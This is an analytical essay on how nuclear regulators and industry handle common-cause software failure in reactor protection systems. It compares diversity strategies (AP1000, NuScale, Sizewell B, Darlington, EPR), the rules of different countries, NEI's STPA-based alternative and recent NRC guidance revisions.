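Two very different systems can still fail together if one depends on the other. Preckshot therefore told analysts to assume that diverse parts fail at the same time unless they are also independent. Separate cabinets, power supplies and electrical isolation are only the beginning, because a bad value can travel along a working data link. He looked for several safeguards:

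- one-way communication between systems, with no need for a reply
- no shared memory
- checks on incoming data before a program uses it
- software that continues to work when the network fails

He doubted claims that an operating system could keep two programs on one computer apart, because a fault in the operating system could break that separation.

A plant can easily miss such a dependence in its displays. It might want to keep its old analog gauges, which look very different from a new digital protection system, as its diverse displays. In a 2015 draft of its review guidance, the NRC warned that these gauges might not qualify if the digital platform supplies their signals. A platform failure could then cause working gauges to show operators wrong values.

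The backup may also need to be independent of the ordinary control system. The *US-APWR Design Control Document*, for a Mitsubishi reactor, describes a backup that differs from the protection system in its software and digital platform, and from the main trip equipment in its hardware. Mitsubishi designed the backup to keep working if a software failure disables both the protection and control systems.

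### A separate backup or two kinds of chip

Westinghouse's AP1000, a large pressurized-water reactor, has a separate Diverse Actuation System that can trip the reactor and start selected safety functions. Revision 17 of the *AP1000 Design Control Document*, which describes the design for licensing, lists two automatic trip signals, low water level in a steam generator and low water level in the pressurizer. By Revision 19, the document had added a third signal, high temperature in the hot leg, which carries heated water out of the reactor.

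Plants usually measure water level from a difference in pressure, so one cause could distort both level readings. The third signal comes from temperature sensors, which work on a different physical principle, so adding it gives the backup the strongest form of signal diversity within its own set of trips.

Westinghouse also changed the equipment behind the backup, as *DAS Platform Technology and Remote Indication Change* (Cernuska, 2007) describes. At Sanmen and Haiyang, two Chinese plants with AP1000 reactors, the backup runs on a Westinghouse platform based on FPGAs. FPGAs need neither an operating system nor an instruction set. The main system runs on microprocessors, so the pair fits Strategy B, with the same company behind both technologies.

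The NRC's concern about software still applies if the backup uses FPGAs, because engineers configure these chips with software tools and the NRC counts logic developed in this way as software.

NuScale, which designs small pressurized-water reactors, built diversity into its protection system. The whole system uses FPGAs, but two of its four measurement channels and one of its two voting divisions use one type of FPGA, and the rest use another. This is closest to Strategy C.

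Such a split could prevent most losses of function caused by chip defects. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each channel fails once in a thousand demands and that a plant condition triggers a defect in each chip type once in 10,000 demands. With only one type of chip, the defect causes about 100 losses of function per million demands. With two types, a defect in one leaves two working channels, just enough for a two-out-of-four vote. The function is then lost only if one of those two channels also fails or if both defects occur at once, which happens about 0.4 times per million demands.

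This calculation covers only the channels and assumes that their defects are unrelated. If one trigger in ten came from a mistake in the shared specification, the rate would rise back to about 10 per million. The split would then reduce the rate by a factor of 10 instead of about 240, and improving the chips would hardly lower it further.

The split also does little to prevent spurious actuation. If a defect makes one type of chip falsely signal danger, the two channels that use it vote to trip, and two votes are enough. Using two types of chip adds a second possible source of such a defect.

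The two designs differ most in what their parts still share:

| Possible shared cause | AP1000's separate backup | NuScale's two chip types |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Fewer functions and its own trip signals, but the same underlying accident analysis | The same safety functions in both halves |
| Tools | Different tools for microprocessors and FPGAs | Different chip tools, though earlier design steps may overlap |
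| Staff | One company, so separate teams matter | One overall designer, so separate teams matter |
| Sensors | Its own sensors, separate from the main system's | Separate sensors in each channel, but measuring the same quantities |
| Data links | Can trip the reactor without the main system's votes | The halves must exchange votes, so the links need strict safeguards |

The AP1000's arrangement defends better against a wrong specification or a corrupted link, because its backup uses its own measurements and decision logic. NuScale's has an advantage after a chip defect, because the surviving half can still start every safety function. The AP1000's backup covers only selected functions, so Westinghouse has to show that those are enough.

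## Stricter and looser rules in other countries

NuScale's use of two types of FPGA would probably not satisfy Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Its inspectors treat FPGAs as software, and where a reactor needs diverse protection systems, they expect at least one to work without a computer. Other regulators accept a digital backup, and several let plants build it to a lower standard than the main system. The regulators share the NRC's worry about software common-cause failure but disagree about how good the backup must be and how soon operators can do its job by hand.

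### What regulators agree on

Many countries base their rules on the safety standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its main standard for plant design, SSR-2/1 (2012, revised 2016), requires designers to consider common-cause failure when they decide where to use diversity, redundancy and physical separation. A more detailed guide, SSG-39, *Design of Instrumentation and Control Systems for Nuclear Power Plants*, covers everything from sensors to the devices that drive valves and pumps, including FPGAs. According to the IAEA's *Criteria for diverse actuation systems for nuclear power plants* (2018), plants often add a diverse actuation system when a common-cause failure could combine with another event to produce unacceptable consequences.

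Western European regulators have agreed on firmer wording for existing reactors, which ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) includes for British inspectors. If a plant cannot demonstrate the integrity of a computer-based protection system "with a high level of confidence", it must provide a diverse means of protection. In theory, a plant with very good evidence for its main system could do without a backup, so much of the argument is about what counts as good evidence.

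The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes technical standards that many countries outside the United States use. IEC 60880 (2006) covers software for the most important safety functions, and IEC 62340 (2007) covers coping with common-cause failure. ONR's 2023 guide still refers inspectors to both. Another standard, IEC 61513, describes software reliability as usually "a qualitative measure", which is close to the NRC staff's view that nobody can yet calculate it.

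The nearest thing to a common rule on software is the *Common Position on the Treatment of Common Cause Failure Caused by Software* (2013), from the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP), in which regulators shared their reviews of new reactors. Twelve countries supported the position, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain, but it binds none of them. For each design-basis event, the regulators want an analysis showing that the plant can cope with a software common-cause failure. The analysis needs to assume only one such failure at a time but must also consider unwanted actions. If the failure could disable a safety function that the event requires, the plant needs a diverse way to respond.

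The regulators did not think quality alone could replace this analysis. They reported that attempts to demonstrate adequate software quality only by checking the product and controlling its development had "proved to be problematic". Like the NRC, they included programmable logic devices.

The common position excludes errors in the system-wide requirements because an analog system would contain them too. A backup could therefore satisfy the position and still share an omission like the one that caused the pressure readings to be discarded.

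Regulators also kept the right to accept other defenses, such as formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a program meets its specification. When a member of the public complained that the NRC's guidance cited only American sources, the staff replied in *Analysis of Public Comments on Branch Technical Position 7-19* that the guidance was consistent with the common position. That is true, but the common position is loose enough to fit rules as different as the American and British ones.

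### Britain's limit on reliability claims

In Britain, plant owners state a probability of failure on demand for each protection system, the chance that it fails when called on to act. For any computer-based system, ONR starts from a claim no better than three failures in ten demands. The owner has to justify any lower probability, and ONR considers one failure in 10,000 demands the lowest that can be justified for a single computer-based safety system.

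The justification has two parts. For "production excellence", the owner shows that the developers followed good standards from the first specification to the final tests. For "independent confidence-building", people who do not work for the supplier examine the finished system. For systems in the highest class, they also analyze the source code and translate the machine code back into a form that engineers can compare with the specification. ONR also strongly recommends statistical testing. About 46,000 tests without a failure support the one in 10,000 figure with 99 percent confidence, and about 30,000 support it with 95 percent confidence.

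The limit is ONR's judgment of what current techniques can support in systems this complex, so more testing alone would not get an applicant past it. ONR accepts that better software engineering might one day justify a lower figure. The limit is not unique to Britain, since ONR also cites SSG-39 and a common position of several European regulators in support of it.

The effect of the limit depends on how often the plant needs the system. If a fault that calls for a reactor trip happens once a year, a computer that fails once in 10,000 demands would miss a trip about once in 10,000 years. A plant that must miss trips much less often needs a second system. For a pipe break that happens once in 10,000 years, the same computer would miss a trip about once in 100 million years, so it might be good enough on its own.

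In an American diversity assessment, these two cases are alike because the analyst assumes in both that the software has failed. The British rule is therefore stricter about the kind of backup, but the arithmetic does not imply that the backup must cover more accidents. British regulators do not rely on the arithmetic alone, since they also supported the common position, which includes an analysis of every design-basis event.

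Two computers, each at the limit, would fail together once in 100 million demands if their failures were independent. ONR does not normally accept multiplying the two failure probabilities in this way. Despite a lot of research, ONR considers it an open question whether anyone can show that two complex computer systems will not tend to fail on the same demands. It therefore expects the second system to use simple hardware. An applicant can still propose two computers as a special case, but has to examine all the relevant technical issues and precedents, obtain an independent assessment and keep the case under review.

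Under ONR's guidance, all of a plant's ordinary computer systems together should also reduce the estimated frequency of a given accident sequence by no more than about a factor of ten. Otherwise, an applicant could multiply the small risk reductions from several such systems and make it look as if the reactor will hardly ever need its protection system.

ONR may soon reconsider these limits. The 2023 edition of the guidance made no technical changes, and ONR scheduled the next major review for December 2026. ONR also commissioned a study of how nuclear and other industries give credit for software reliability. The researchers reviewed 52 documents and held workshops with industry and inspectors to find possible improvements to the guidance.

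### Sizewell B and Darlington

Sizewell B, a pressurized-water reactor on England's east coast, has a computer-based primary protection system and a secondary one built from laddics, magnetic logic elements that contain no software. For the most frequent faults, the plant's safety case claimed that both systems would fail together no more than once in 10 million demands.

British regulators have given two figures for the computers' share of this claim. *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture* (2009), a letter from ONR's predecessor, the Health and Safety Executive, gives one failure in 10,000 demands for the computers alone. ONR's guide splits the combined claim into one in 1,000 for the computers and one in 10,000 for the hardware. The two accounts are compatible if the safety case claimed less reliability for the computers in combination with the hardware than alone.

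The combined figure also depends heavily on the computers and the hardware failing independently. If one in every hundred computer failures also disabled the hardware, both would fail about once in 100,000 demands, a hundred times as often as claimed. Simple hardware makes a shared failure less likely but does not rule it out.

Each of the four heavy-water reactors at the Darlington plant in Ontario has two complete shutdown systems. One drops neutron-absorbing rods, and the other injects a solution of gadolinium, which also absorbs neutrons, into the heavy water around the fuel channels. Both systems use computers, with separately developed software. Canada's regulator was not satisfied with the evidence for this software and allowed the plant to start only after engineers had checked the code against a mathematical statement of its requirements.

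Canada's rules, as listed in MDEP's survey of national rules, are consistent with this design. For the most important software, Canada requires a backup of full safety class, but the backup can be software-based if it is fully diverse.

Darlington is better protected than Sizewell B against a mechanical failure, since jammed rods would not stop the gadolinium injection. It is less protected against a software defect, because Sizewell B's second system has no software, while Darlington's owner has to rely on its two programs not containing the same mistake. ONR regards that sort of claim as unproven. The mathematical checks on Darlington's programs reduce the risk of coding mistakes but not of wrong requirements.

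### The EPR dispute

The French company Areva developed the EPR, a large pressurized-water reactor, and offered it in several countries at once, so regulators there reviewed nearly the same design at nearly the same time. The first two EPRs under construction were Olkiluoto 3 in Finland and Flamanville 3 in France, and the French utility EDF wanted to build more in Britain.

The EPR design used two digital platforms. Teleperm XS, developed specially for the nuclear industry, ran the main protection system. SPPA-T2000, a conventional industrial product, controlled the plant in normal operation and performed some protection functions, including a second reactor trip. Using two platforms gave the design some diversity, but many data links connected them.

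In April 2009 HSE told Areva and EDF that the issue could prevent approval of the design in Britain. It judged the arrangement overly complex and gave several reasons:

- One company had originally developed both computer systems.
- Less important systems could send signals such as permissions to the protection system, whereas British practice allowed communication only in the other direction.
- The main reactor controls ran on the same platform as the protection system, so one defect might disrupt the reactor and disable its protection.
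- The control rooms had no manual controls or displays of the highest safety class.

HSE also objected to the failure rates EDF and Areva claimed, which were one failure in 100,000 demands for the main system and one in 10,000 for the other, or one in a billion for both together. The combined figure was a hundred times better than the claim for Sizewell B, which had a hardware backup. As far as HSE knew, nobody had developed SPPA-T2000 to the standards for nuclear protection systems, and it thought the figures would be very difficult, if not impossible, to substantiate. More credible figures would have pushed the estimated risk close to or beyond HSE's limits, so the companies had little room to lower their claims without changing the design. HSE suggested a hardware backup like the one planned for Olkiluoto 3.

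On November 2, 2009, the British, French and Finnish regulators issued the *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (ASN, 2009). They agreed that the EPR's original design did not comply with the principle of independence because of the "very high degree of complex interconnectivity" between the control and safety systems. They expected the solutions to differ between countries but to reach equivalent levels of safety.

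Areva replied the same day in *Communication from nuclear safety authorities* (2009), writing that nobody had called the reactor's safety into question and that the company was adapting the design "to meet local standards". This played down the problem, since three regulators had just found the same weakness in designs that differed only slightly.

In France, EDF copied some protection functions from the industrial platform SPPA-T2000 onto Teleperm XS, so that the plant would keep them if SPPA-T2000 failed during certain accidents. ASN (2012) accepted the change and lifted its reservations in April 2012, subject to a review of the detailed design. However, the copied functions still ran on a computer, and the change made the plant more dependent on Teleperm XS.

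Finland went further and had a separate hardwired backup, which World Nuclear News' *Stuk requests more details on EPR systems* described in 2010 as analog. By then the Finnish regulator, STUK, foresaw no further notable changes to the design, but wanted the owner to define more clearly how systems that back each other up would stay independent. In 2014, World Nuclear News' *Regulator approves Olkiluoto I&C architecture* reported that STUK had approved the overall design, though the supplier still had to finish analyzing possible failures.

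Accounts differ on whether the Finnish backup is hardwired. In a 2010 comparison of diversity strategies for the NRC, Oak Ridge researchers listed Olkiluoto 3 as a plant that pairs microprocessors with programmable logic chips. Engineers might still call a system with such chips hardwired, but Britain's ONR would assess it as software.

Britain's solution changed the most. According to ONR, EDF and Areva reduced their reliability claims for the computers, made the protection system's network links to less important systems one-way, and added displays and manual controls of the highest safety class, as well as a Non-Computerised Safety System. ONR's *Design Information for Non-Computerised Safety System Required* shows that the regulator accepted a commitment to build this system before seeing a detailed design, then required the details before it would close the issue.

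MDEP's *Common Positions on the EPR Instrumentation and Controls Design* (2020) attributes these differences partly to customers' preferences and to the choices of the companies that designed the control systems. MDEP's regulators reported no significant problems with the Teleperm XS platform, which gives some support to France's reliance on it, though the British regulator had not yet been able to review the program that would run on it in the British plant.

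The same regulators considered backups an effective way to strengthen the EPR, provided that they did not make the overall system too complex or too hard to maintain. They wrote that, in experience with safety systems, common-cause faults came mainly from incorrect maintenance or calibration rather than design. Every extra system needs more maintenance and calibration, so they warned against presuming that adding one always increases safety. They gave no figures, and a record dominated by maintenance errors is little evidence of how bad a rare software defect would be. Their warning still carries weight because they had asked for changes to the design, and two of them had ended up with a hardwired backup.

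### How the countries compare

MDEP listed national rules for eleven countries in the annex to its 2013 position and left South Africa's entry blank. The table follows that list but takes British and Finnish details from later guides, so some of the other entries may be out of date. "Common position" means one software common-cause failure at a time, together with each design-basis event. "Safety" equipment has to meet the strictest requirements.

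| Country | Failure assumed | Class of backup | Can it be digital? | Can operators do the job instead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Common position, and no computer better than 1 failure in 10,000 demands | Safety or safety-related | Hardware strongly preferred | Typically if 30 minutes are available |
| Canada | Common position | Safety, for the most important software | Yes, with full diversity | Yes, under licensing conditions; a manager must approve if action is needed within 20 minutes |
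| China | Common position | Non-safety is enough | Yes, with adequate diversity | Yes, but automatic backup recommended within 30 minutes |
| Finland | Common position, plus limits on the effects of control failures | Lower safety class is enough | Yes, with adequate diversity | No requirements |
| France | Common position | Lower safety class | Yes, with adequate diversity | Yes, but automatic backup recommended within 30 minutes |
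| India | Common position | Safety | Yes, with adequate diversity | Not in the first 30 minutes |
| Japan | Common position | Non-safety is enough | Entry mentions only hardwired systems | Yes, with no time requirement |
| Russia | Common position | Safety | Yes | Operators may not act against safety for 30 minutes |
| South Korea | Common position | Non-safety hardware, safety-related software | Yes, with adequate diversity | Not for reactor trip, but yes for emergency cooling |
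| United Arab Emirates | Common position | Non-safety is enough | Yes, with adequate diversity | Not in the first 30 minutes |
| United States | Common position, as a beyond-design-basis event | Non-safety, with enhanced quality | Yes, with adequate diversity | Yes, but automatic backup recommended within 30 minutes |

No country is strictest in every column. Britain has the strongest preference for hardware, but India and Russia are stricter about requiring the backup to be safety equipment. Japan has looser quality requirements for the backup than India, but its entry doesn't cover digital backups.

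The thirty-minute figure appears in most rows, but its force varies by country. Suppose the main system fails during a leak and the plant needs extra cooling water within 25 minutes. An Indian plant could not count on its operators to start the pumps. An American, French or Chinese plant would have a recommendation to automate the job but might argue that its operators had enough time. A Japanese plant would face no fixed time requirement. The Russian rule instead stops operators from interfering with safety systems that are already working.

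Finland's general rules allow a digital backup of a lower safety class, so they are looser than Olkiluoto 3 might suggest, but they strictly limit how far a failure may spread. STUK's *Guide YVL B.1* (2019) requires designers to consider software errors and to analyze all possible failure modes of the control and protection systems, including functions that cross from one system to another. It also addresses spurious actuation directly. If a control system outside the safety classes starts an event, the result must be no worse than the disturbances expected during a plant's lifetime. Even the backup protection system must not make an accident much worse if it fails.

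STUK also asks designers to allow for a common-cause failure in a plant's emergency power supply, for example by providing a diverse supply. The Finnish requirements therefore extend beyond software to a weakness that no choice of processor would remove.

Regulators are now working on a successor to the 2013 position through the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body. Garcia, an NRC engineer who leads the group writing it, describes the draft framework in *Nuclear Energy Agency's Consensus Position on the Common Cause Failure*. The framework keeps diversity as "the primary means" of dealing with systematic faults, but its list of causes is longer than the old one and includes maintenance errors, cyberattacks and failures of cooling or power.

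The draft also gives designers more ways to comply. They can show that a common-cause failure is not significant to the plant's risk, and they can adjust the depth of the analysis to the consequences. They may not need another control system if the reactor's own physics shuts it down or cools it, and Garcia suggests that designers consider such features first.

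## The industry's case for alternatives to a diverse backup

US plant owners want the NRC to go further than Garcia's draft in the same direction. Their trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), accepts that redundant software can fail together but argues that engineers should look for the causes in each design, remove or contain them, and add a diverse backup only where their analysis shows that one is needed. EPRI supplies most of the methods for doing this.

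### What has changed since 1993

Campbell (2022) made NEI's case in a letter to the NRC, *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations*, while the staff were considering expanding the 1993 policy. He pointed out that analog equipment can also fail from a common cause, and that plants deal with this through quality assurance, testing and maintenance. He wrote that digital systems are the only ones for which the NRC assumes the failure happens and accepts only diversity as a remedy. This contrast is slightly overstated, because the 1984 rule on failed shutdowns already required diverse equipment whatever the cause of the failure.

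Campbell traced the policy to three concerns the NRC staff had in 1991: plants had little experience with digital equipment, few standards covered its design, and there was little guidance on developing software. Standards bodies have since filled the last two gaps, and the NRC has endorsed many of their standards and accepted several digital platforms. Carmakers, airlines and chemical plants use digital safety systems widely. One utility also reported far fewer reactor trips after it installed digital feedwater and turbine controls, but those controls run continuously, so their record is weak evidence about protection software that rarely has to respond to a real accident.

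That answers the three worries fairly well, but it doesn't answer the staff's other objection, that nobody can quantify how reliable such software is. Better standards probably make defects rarer, but they don't show how many remain.

Campbell's legal point is stronger. In its review guidance at the time, the NRC interpreted Criterion 22 as requiring functional diversity, but the criterion mentions diversity only as an example of the design techniques it calls for. On Campbell's reading, the NRC could accept other measures without changing any regulation. But both of the criterion's examples are forms of diversity, so an applicant who offers something else would still have to show that it works.

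### Mistakes that a backup would copy

NEI's best technical argument, which EPRI also makes, is that diversity does little against a wrong requirement that both systems share. Testing won't reveal the mistake, because the testers check each system against the same requirement. Campbell cites EPRI research on nuclear plant events that found requirements errors to be the leading contributing factor. That research covered severe accidents, which are few and happened in plants with mostly analog protection, so it is weak evidence about where software defects come from. Campbell also cites aviation experts who blame the complexity of diverse systems for errors that led to aircraft accidents.

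The value of a backup depends heavily on how many dangerous defects it shares with the main system. Suppose the backup also fails once in 100 demands for reasons of its own. If it shares 5 percent of the main system's dangerous defects, adding it cuts losses of function by a factor of about 17. If it shares half of them, the factor is only about 2. If all the dangerous defects were equally likely to cause a failure, a hazard analysis that found and removed 90 percent of them would cut losses of function by a factor of 10, less than the first backup would but much more than the second.

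Engineers don't know either fraction for protection systems. A backup that measures a different quantity should be closer to the first case, and one that another vendor writes from the same specification may be closer to the second. The arithmetic also favors using both diversity and hazard analysis where a plant can afford it, and Campbell calls the two complementary. He objects to the rule that a plant must have diversity whether or not an analysis finds a use for it.

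### How the hazard analysis works

NEI's alternative relies on Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It treats an accident as a failure of control, which need not involve a broken part. The hypothetical program that discards high pressure readings shows how an analysis might go:

1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or a release of radioactive material, and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is a reactor at full power with its pressure rising toward the limit of the vessel.
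2. They draw the control structure, the feedback loops that connect sensors, programs, operators and equipment.
3. They ask when each control action, or its absence, would lead to a hazard. Withholding a trip while the pressure is above the set point is an unsafe control action.
4. They look for loss scenarios, the ways in which the unsafe action could come about. In this one, the program takes a true reading for a broken sensor.
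5. They choose control methods that prevent the scenario, or detect it and recover. The program might count a discarded reading as a vote to trip.

The analysts ask when the program would withhold a trip, so they don't have to name the accident that the specification omitted. An analysis that examined each part separately for ways it could break might well miss the problem, because every part works as its designer intended. If the same scenario could produce the unsafe action in several divisions, it counts as a common-cause failure under NEI's method.

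Campbell offers some evidence that this works in practice. Researchers gave engineering teams the designs of digital systems with defects that had caused real events or had been found late in a project. Using the new methods, the teams found the errors earlier in the design process, or dealt with them where traditional diversity and defense in depth had not. This is the most persuasive evidence in NEI's case, because the defects were real and the teams did not know about them. But Campbell's source is John Thomas of MIT, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, and Campbell doesn't say how many defects the teams missed. Without that count, nobody can work out how many defects such an analysis would leave in a new design.

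### The safety case in NEI 20-07

NEI wants to turn this kind of analysis into something a plant can submit to the NRC. Its proposal, known as NEI 20-07, has gone through several drafts, the latest public one being NEI's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure in High Safety-Significant Safety-Related Digital I&C* (2023). The draft takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument that supports each claim with reasons and evidence. NEI writes two of its tiers once for everybody, and each plant writes the third:

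| Tier | Claim | Author | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The process adequately identifies possible common-cause failures | NEI | The two tiers below |
| 2 | EPRI's methods can find and treat such failures if engineers apply them properly | NEI | Grounds for trusting the methods, and criteria for applying them properly |
| 3 | This plant applied them properly to this system | Applicant | The plant's own results from the methods |

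The results in the third tier come from three EPRI documents that engineers use in sequence. They first follow the *Digital Engineering Guide* to produce the design documentation. They then use Hazards and Consequence Analysis in Digital Systems (HAZCADS), which applies STPA, to find the unsafe control actions and give each a risk reduction target, the improvement needed to keep the plant's risk tolerable. Any unsafe action that could occur in several divisions and contribute to core damage or a large early release of radioactivity counts as a common-cause failure. Finally, they use the Digital Reliability Analysis Methodology (DRAM) to find the scenarios that could lead to each of these failures and assign control methods to those scenarios in proportion to the risk.

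Suppose that complete loss of the digital system would add one core-damage accident per 1,000 reactor-years to a plant's estimated risk, and that an increase of only one per million is acceptable. The control methods then have to reduce the added risk by a factor of 1,000. DRAM's methods have preset scores that draw on IEC 61508, a safety-electronics standard that the petrochemical industry uses. Diversity can be one of the methods, but a plant could in principle reach its target without it.

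According to NEI, the finished case is a new type of diversity assessment. It has to show that engineers identified the credible and likely sources of common-cause failure and reasonably prevented, mitigated or otherwise resolved each one. It also assumes that the system already meets the ordinary rules on quality, single failures and separation from control systems.

### What the NRC has decided about it

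The NRC has apparently not endorsed NEI 20-07, which followed an earlier NEI guide on the subject that NRC staff commented on in 2017. By the summer of 2021, NEI had decided to discard its first drafts and start again with STPA. *Summary of the Public Meeting to Discuss the Nuclear Energy Institute's Pre-Submittal* (Govan, 2021) records the staff's views on the new plan.

The scoring worried them most. They asked for evidence that each control method reduces risk by as much as its score implies, and that the scores can validly be added. The planned scores were logarithmic, so adding them multiplies the risk reductions. Three methods that each cut the risk tenfold would give the factor of 1,000 in the illustration only if each caught defects that the others missed. Britain's ONR will not normally make a similar assumption about two computers.

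The staff also thought the scores would be subjective and might vary from one plant owner to another. They accepted qualitative judgment for less important systems, but warned that using it to justify a protection system without diversity would be a significant challenge. They asked what would happen if a plant later changed a control method that its safety case relied on, and NEI had no specific answer at the meeting.

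NEI submitted the current draft in July 2023, two months after the Commission expanded its policy, and asked the NRC to keep it confidential. The NRC refused in a letter, *Nuclear Energy Institute Technical Report NEI 20-07, Draft Revision E* (2024), partly because much of the material was already public. NEI then replaced the draft with a public version that omits nearly all of the detailed argument, so outside engineers cannot check it. NRC staff discussed their feedback with NEI in April 2024, and the NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2024) lists another meeting that July about NEI's planned changes. A plant that wants to use the method now would have to defend it in its own application.

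### Whether an analysis has to be complete

In late 2023 NEI was the only organization to comment on the NRC's draft of its current review guidance. The draft told reviewers that if an applicant used a hazard analysis in place of diversity, someone should confirm independently that the analysis was "correct and complete". NEI objected that no accident analysis meets that standard. Plants analyze the most credible accidents and those that bound the others, and the NRC accepts this as reasonable assurance of safety. NEI asked for the same treatment of hazard analyses, so that an applicant would need to consider only a sufficient range of hazards.

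NRC staff answered in *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan Branch Technical Position* that plants need diversity and defense in depth because nobody can ensure that a design is completely free from common-cause failure. An applicant who wants less of them should therefore justify the reduction, for example by showing confidence that the design is correct and complete. The staff reworded the criterion for clarity but did not adopt NEI's wording.

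NEI's comparison with accident analysis has a weakness. A large pipe break can represent many smaller ones because engineers know how the effects vary with the size of the break. They have no such scale for software defects, so a list of the most likely ones doesn't bound the effects of the rest. Losing everything the software does comes closest to bounding them, and the diversity assessment already assumes that loss.

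The industry sees the staff's position as a demand for perfection. A speaker at an NRC meeting, who had been through a decade of approval and installation for a digital protection system at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, complained that the agency wanted "absolute certainty" where the law's usual test is reasonable assurance. The length of the reviews gives the complaint some force. But the policy does not require plants to prove that their software is free of defects. Plants may run software that may contain defects as long as they could cope with its failure, and the question of completeness comes up only when they want to drop that protection.

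The staff conceded some smaller points. NEI suggested a watchdog as an example of a design feature that could deal with a common-cause failure without a full backup, and the staff added an example of an alternative approach to the guidance. A watchdog is a timer, independent of the main software, that puts the equipment into its safe state if the program stops responding. It would catch processors freezing in all four divisions at once, but not the program that discards high readings, because that program never stops running.

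On other points the staff held firm:

- NEI wanted reviewers to consider only failures that might cause the loss of a safety function. The staff replied that for some designs this may not be the only concern, and a spurious actuation is an obvious example.
- NEI wanted a general exemption for systems that only send data out and receive nothing back. The staff said they could not write such conditions for all possible designs.
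- NEI wanted to use realistic estimates of the probability of a software common-cause failure in plant risk studies. The staff refused for the reason Dorman had given, too little experience, though a reviewer could accept a conservative value below 1.

### A lighter assessment for smaller changes

For less important equipment, the NRC already accepts much of what NEI asks for. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a plant can change its equipment without prior approval if, among other things, the change does not noticeably raise the likelihood of an accident or malfunction or create a new kind of either. Plants had long used a 2002 NEI guide to make digital changes this way, but NRC inspectors found that the plants documented their reasoning inconsistently. NEI's *Industry readying for digital upgrades of safety-related instrumentation and control systems* describes more than three years of work and over 50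 public meetings to produce clearer guidance.

The result was Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-22, Supplement 1, in which the NRC (2018) explained how a plant can judge the likelihood of a software failure without calculating it. The plant's engineers write a qualitative assessment of three factors:

- **Design attributes:** features that prevent or limit failures, such as watchdogs, self-testing, a simple and highly testable design, or diversity.
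- **Quality of the design process:** recognized standards, qualified suppliers, and tests against hazards such as earthquakes and electrical interference.
- **Operating experience:** a good record for equipment with a substantially similar architecture, in similar conditions of use.

The engineers weigh the three together. A long operating record can make up for some weakness in the other two but can never replace them. A device simple enough to test thoroughly can make up for a short record.

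Engineers have to determine whether the likelihood of a software common-cause failure is "sufficiently low." NEI's older guide defines this as much less likely than the single failures covered in the plant's safety analysis, and about as likely as the common-cause failures the analysis leaves out, such as design flaws and errors in maintenance or calibration. If so, the engineers can ignore the failure's effects in the 10 CFR 50.59 evaluation. Otherwise, they have to consider those effects, change the design, or rely on backups the plant already has.

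This is a comparison with other neglected failures, some of which, such as the maintenance and calibration errors that worried the EPR's reviewers, are not especially rare. A plant could therefore meet the second half of the definition with software that fails about as often as technicians make the same mistake in several divisions. That is probably good enough for a chiller or a chart recorder, since the consequences of failure are limited and other equipment can usually compensate.

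The NRC's examples of suitable changes include digital relays, controls for chillers and for the systems that support emergency diesel generators, circuit breakers with embedded digital devices, and control systems outside the safety classes. The guidance assumes that the new equipment doesn't link previously separate divisions or systems, and calls for a careful review if it does. It "is not directed toward" replacing the reactor protection system, the system that starts emergency cooling, or the internal logic of either, because this would probably involve additional considerations.

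### The November 2026 draft

Many in the industry took that last statement as a ban. In Reuters Events' *US operator urges faster changes to I&C rules holding back digitization*, Connelly called the rules on software common-cause failure and 10 CFR 50.59 the greatest regulatory barriers to digital safety systems. According to NRC's *Modernizing the Regulatory Infrastructure for Digital I&C*, by early 2025 plants were making digital upgrades under 10 CFR 50.59 and using license amendments for the more extensive ones.

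The NRC now proposes to remove the wording. On November 20, 2026, it published draft revisions of the 2002 summary and its 2018 supplement for comment (Federal Register document 2026-23629, docket NRC-2026-5248). The agency says the wording "gave a mistaken impression" that the guidance restricted plants from modifying or replacing protection systems under 10 CFR 50.59. The draft would also clarify that the qualitative assessment is meant for software common-cause failure, and would encourage plants to use the latest versions of other guidance. The 30-day comment period was still open in early December, and the staff will decide whether to issue the revision after considering the comments.

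If the sentence were deleted, an owner who found that a common-cause failure of a new protection system was sufficiently unlikely could leave its effects out of the evaluation. The NRC would then not review the design before the plant installed it, unless another criterion required a license amendment. But the staff have resisted arguments of that kind for protection systems, in Dorman's paper and at the 2021 meeting on NEI 20-07. NEI said at that meeting that its method was not for changes under 10 CFR 50.59.

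Other parts of the 2018 guidance would still limit what plants can do, unless the NRC changes them too. A change that reduces redundancy, diversity, separation or independence needs prior approval, and under the guidance, combining functions in one device or sharing a network or power supply can have that effect. Modern protection systems often combine reactor trip and emergency cooling on one platform. An owner who replaced the old equipment with separate digital units, function by function, would have a better chance of avoiding a license amendment than one who bought an integrated system.

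## The attempt to let risk estimates decide

Since May 2023, owners who need a license amendment have also been able to use the plant's risk study to argue that a software common-cause failure would add too little risk to justify a diverse backup. A risk study lists the events that could start an accident. For each one, analysts multiply its yearly frequency by the chance that the equipment and operators meant to deal with it will fail. The sum of the results is the core-damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that severely damage the reactor's fuel.

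The NRC calls this a risk-informed approach because reviewers weigh the estimate together with safety margins and defense in depth. But the calculation needs a probability for the software failure, which NRC staff say nobody can supply.

### What the staff asked for

Under the 1993 policy, a plant needed a diverse backup for any safety function that a postulated software failure could disable. The staff had since begun to use risk to excuse less important systems from a full assessment, but thought they needed the Commission's permission to do so for protection systems.

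Dorman (2022) asked for that permission in August 2022, in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation*. He argued that digital design processes had matured, as had the NRC's guidance on risk-informed decisions and its methods for checking whether a plant's risk study is good enough to rely on. The staff would keep the old path and add a new one. The NRC's attached flowchart, *Proposed Expanded Policy for Digital I&C CCFs*, shows the two side by side. In principle, an applicant on the new path could have no automatic backup even for the most important functions.

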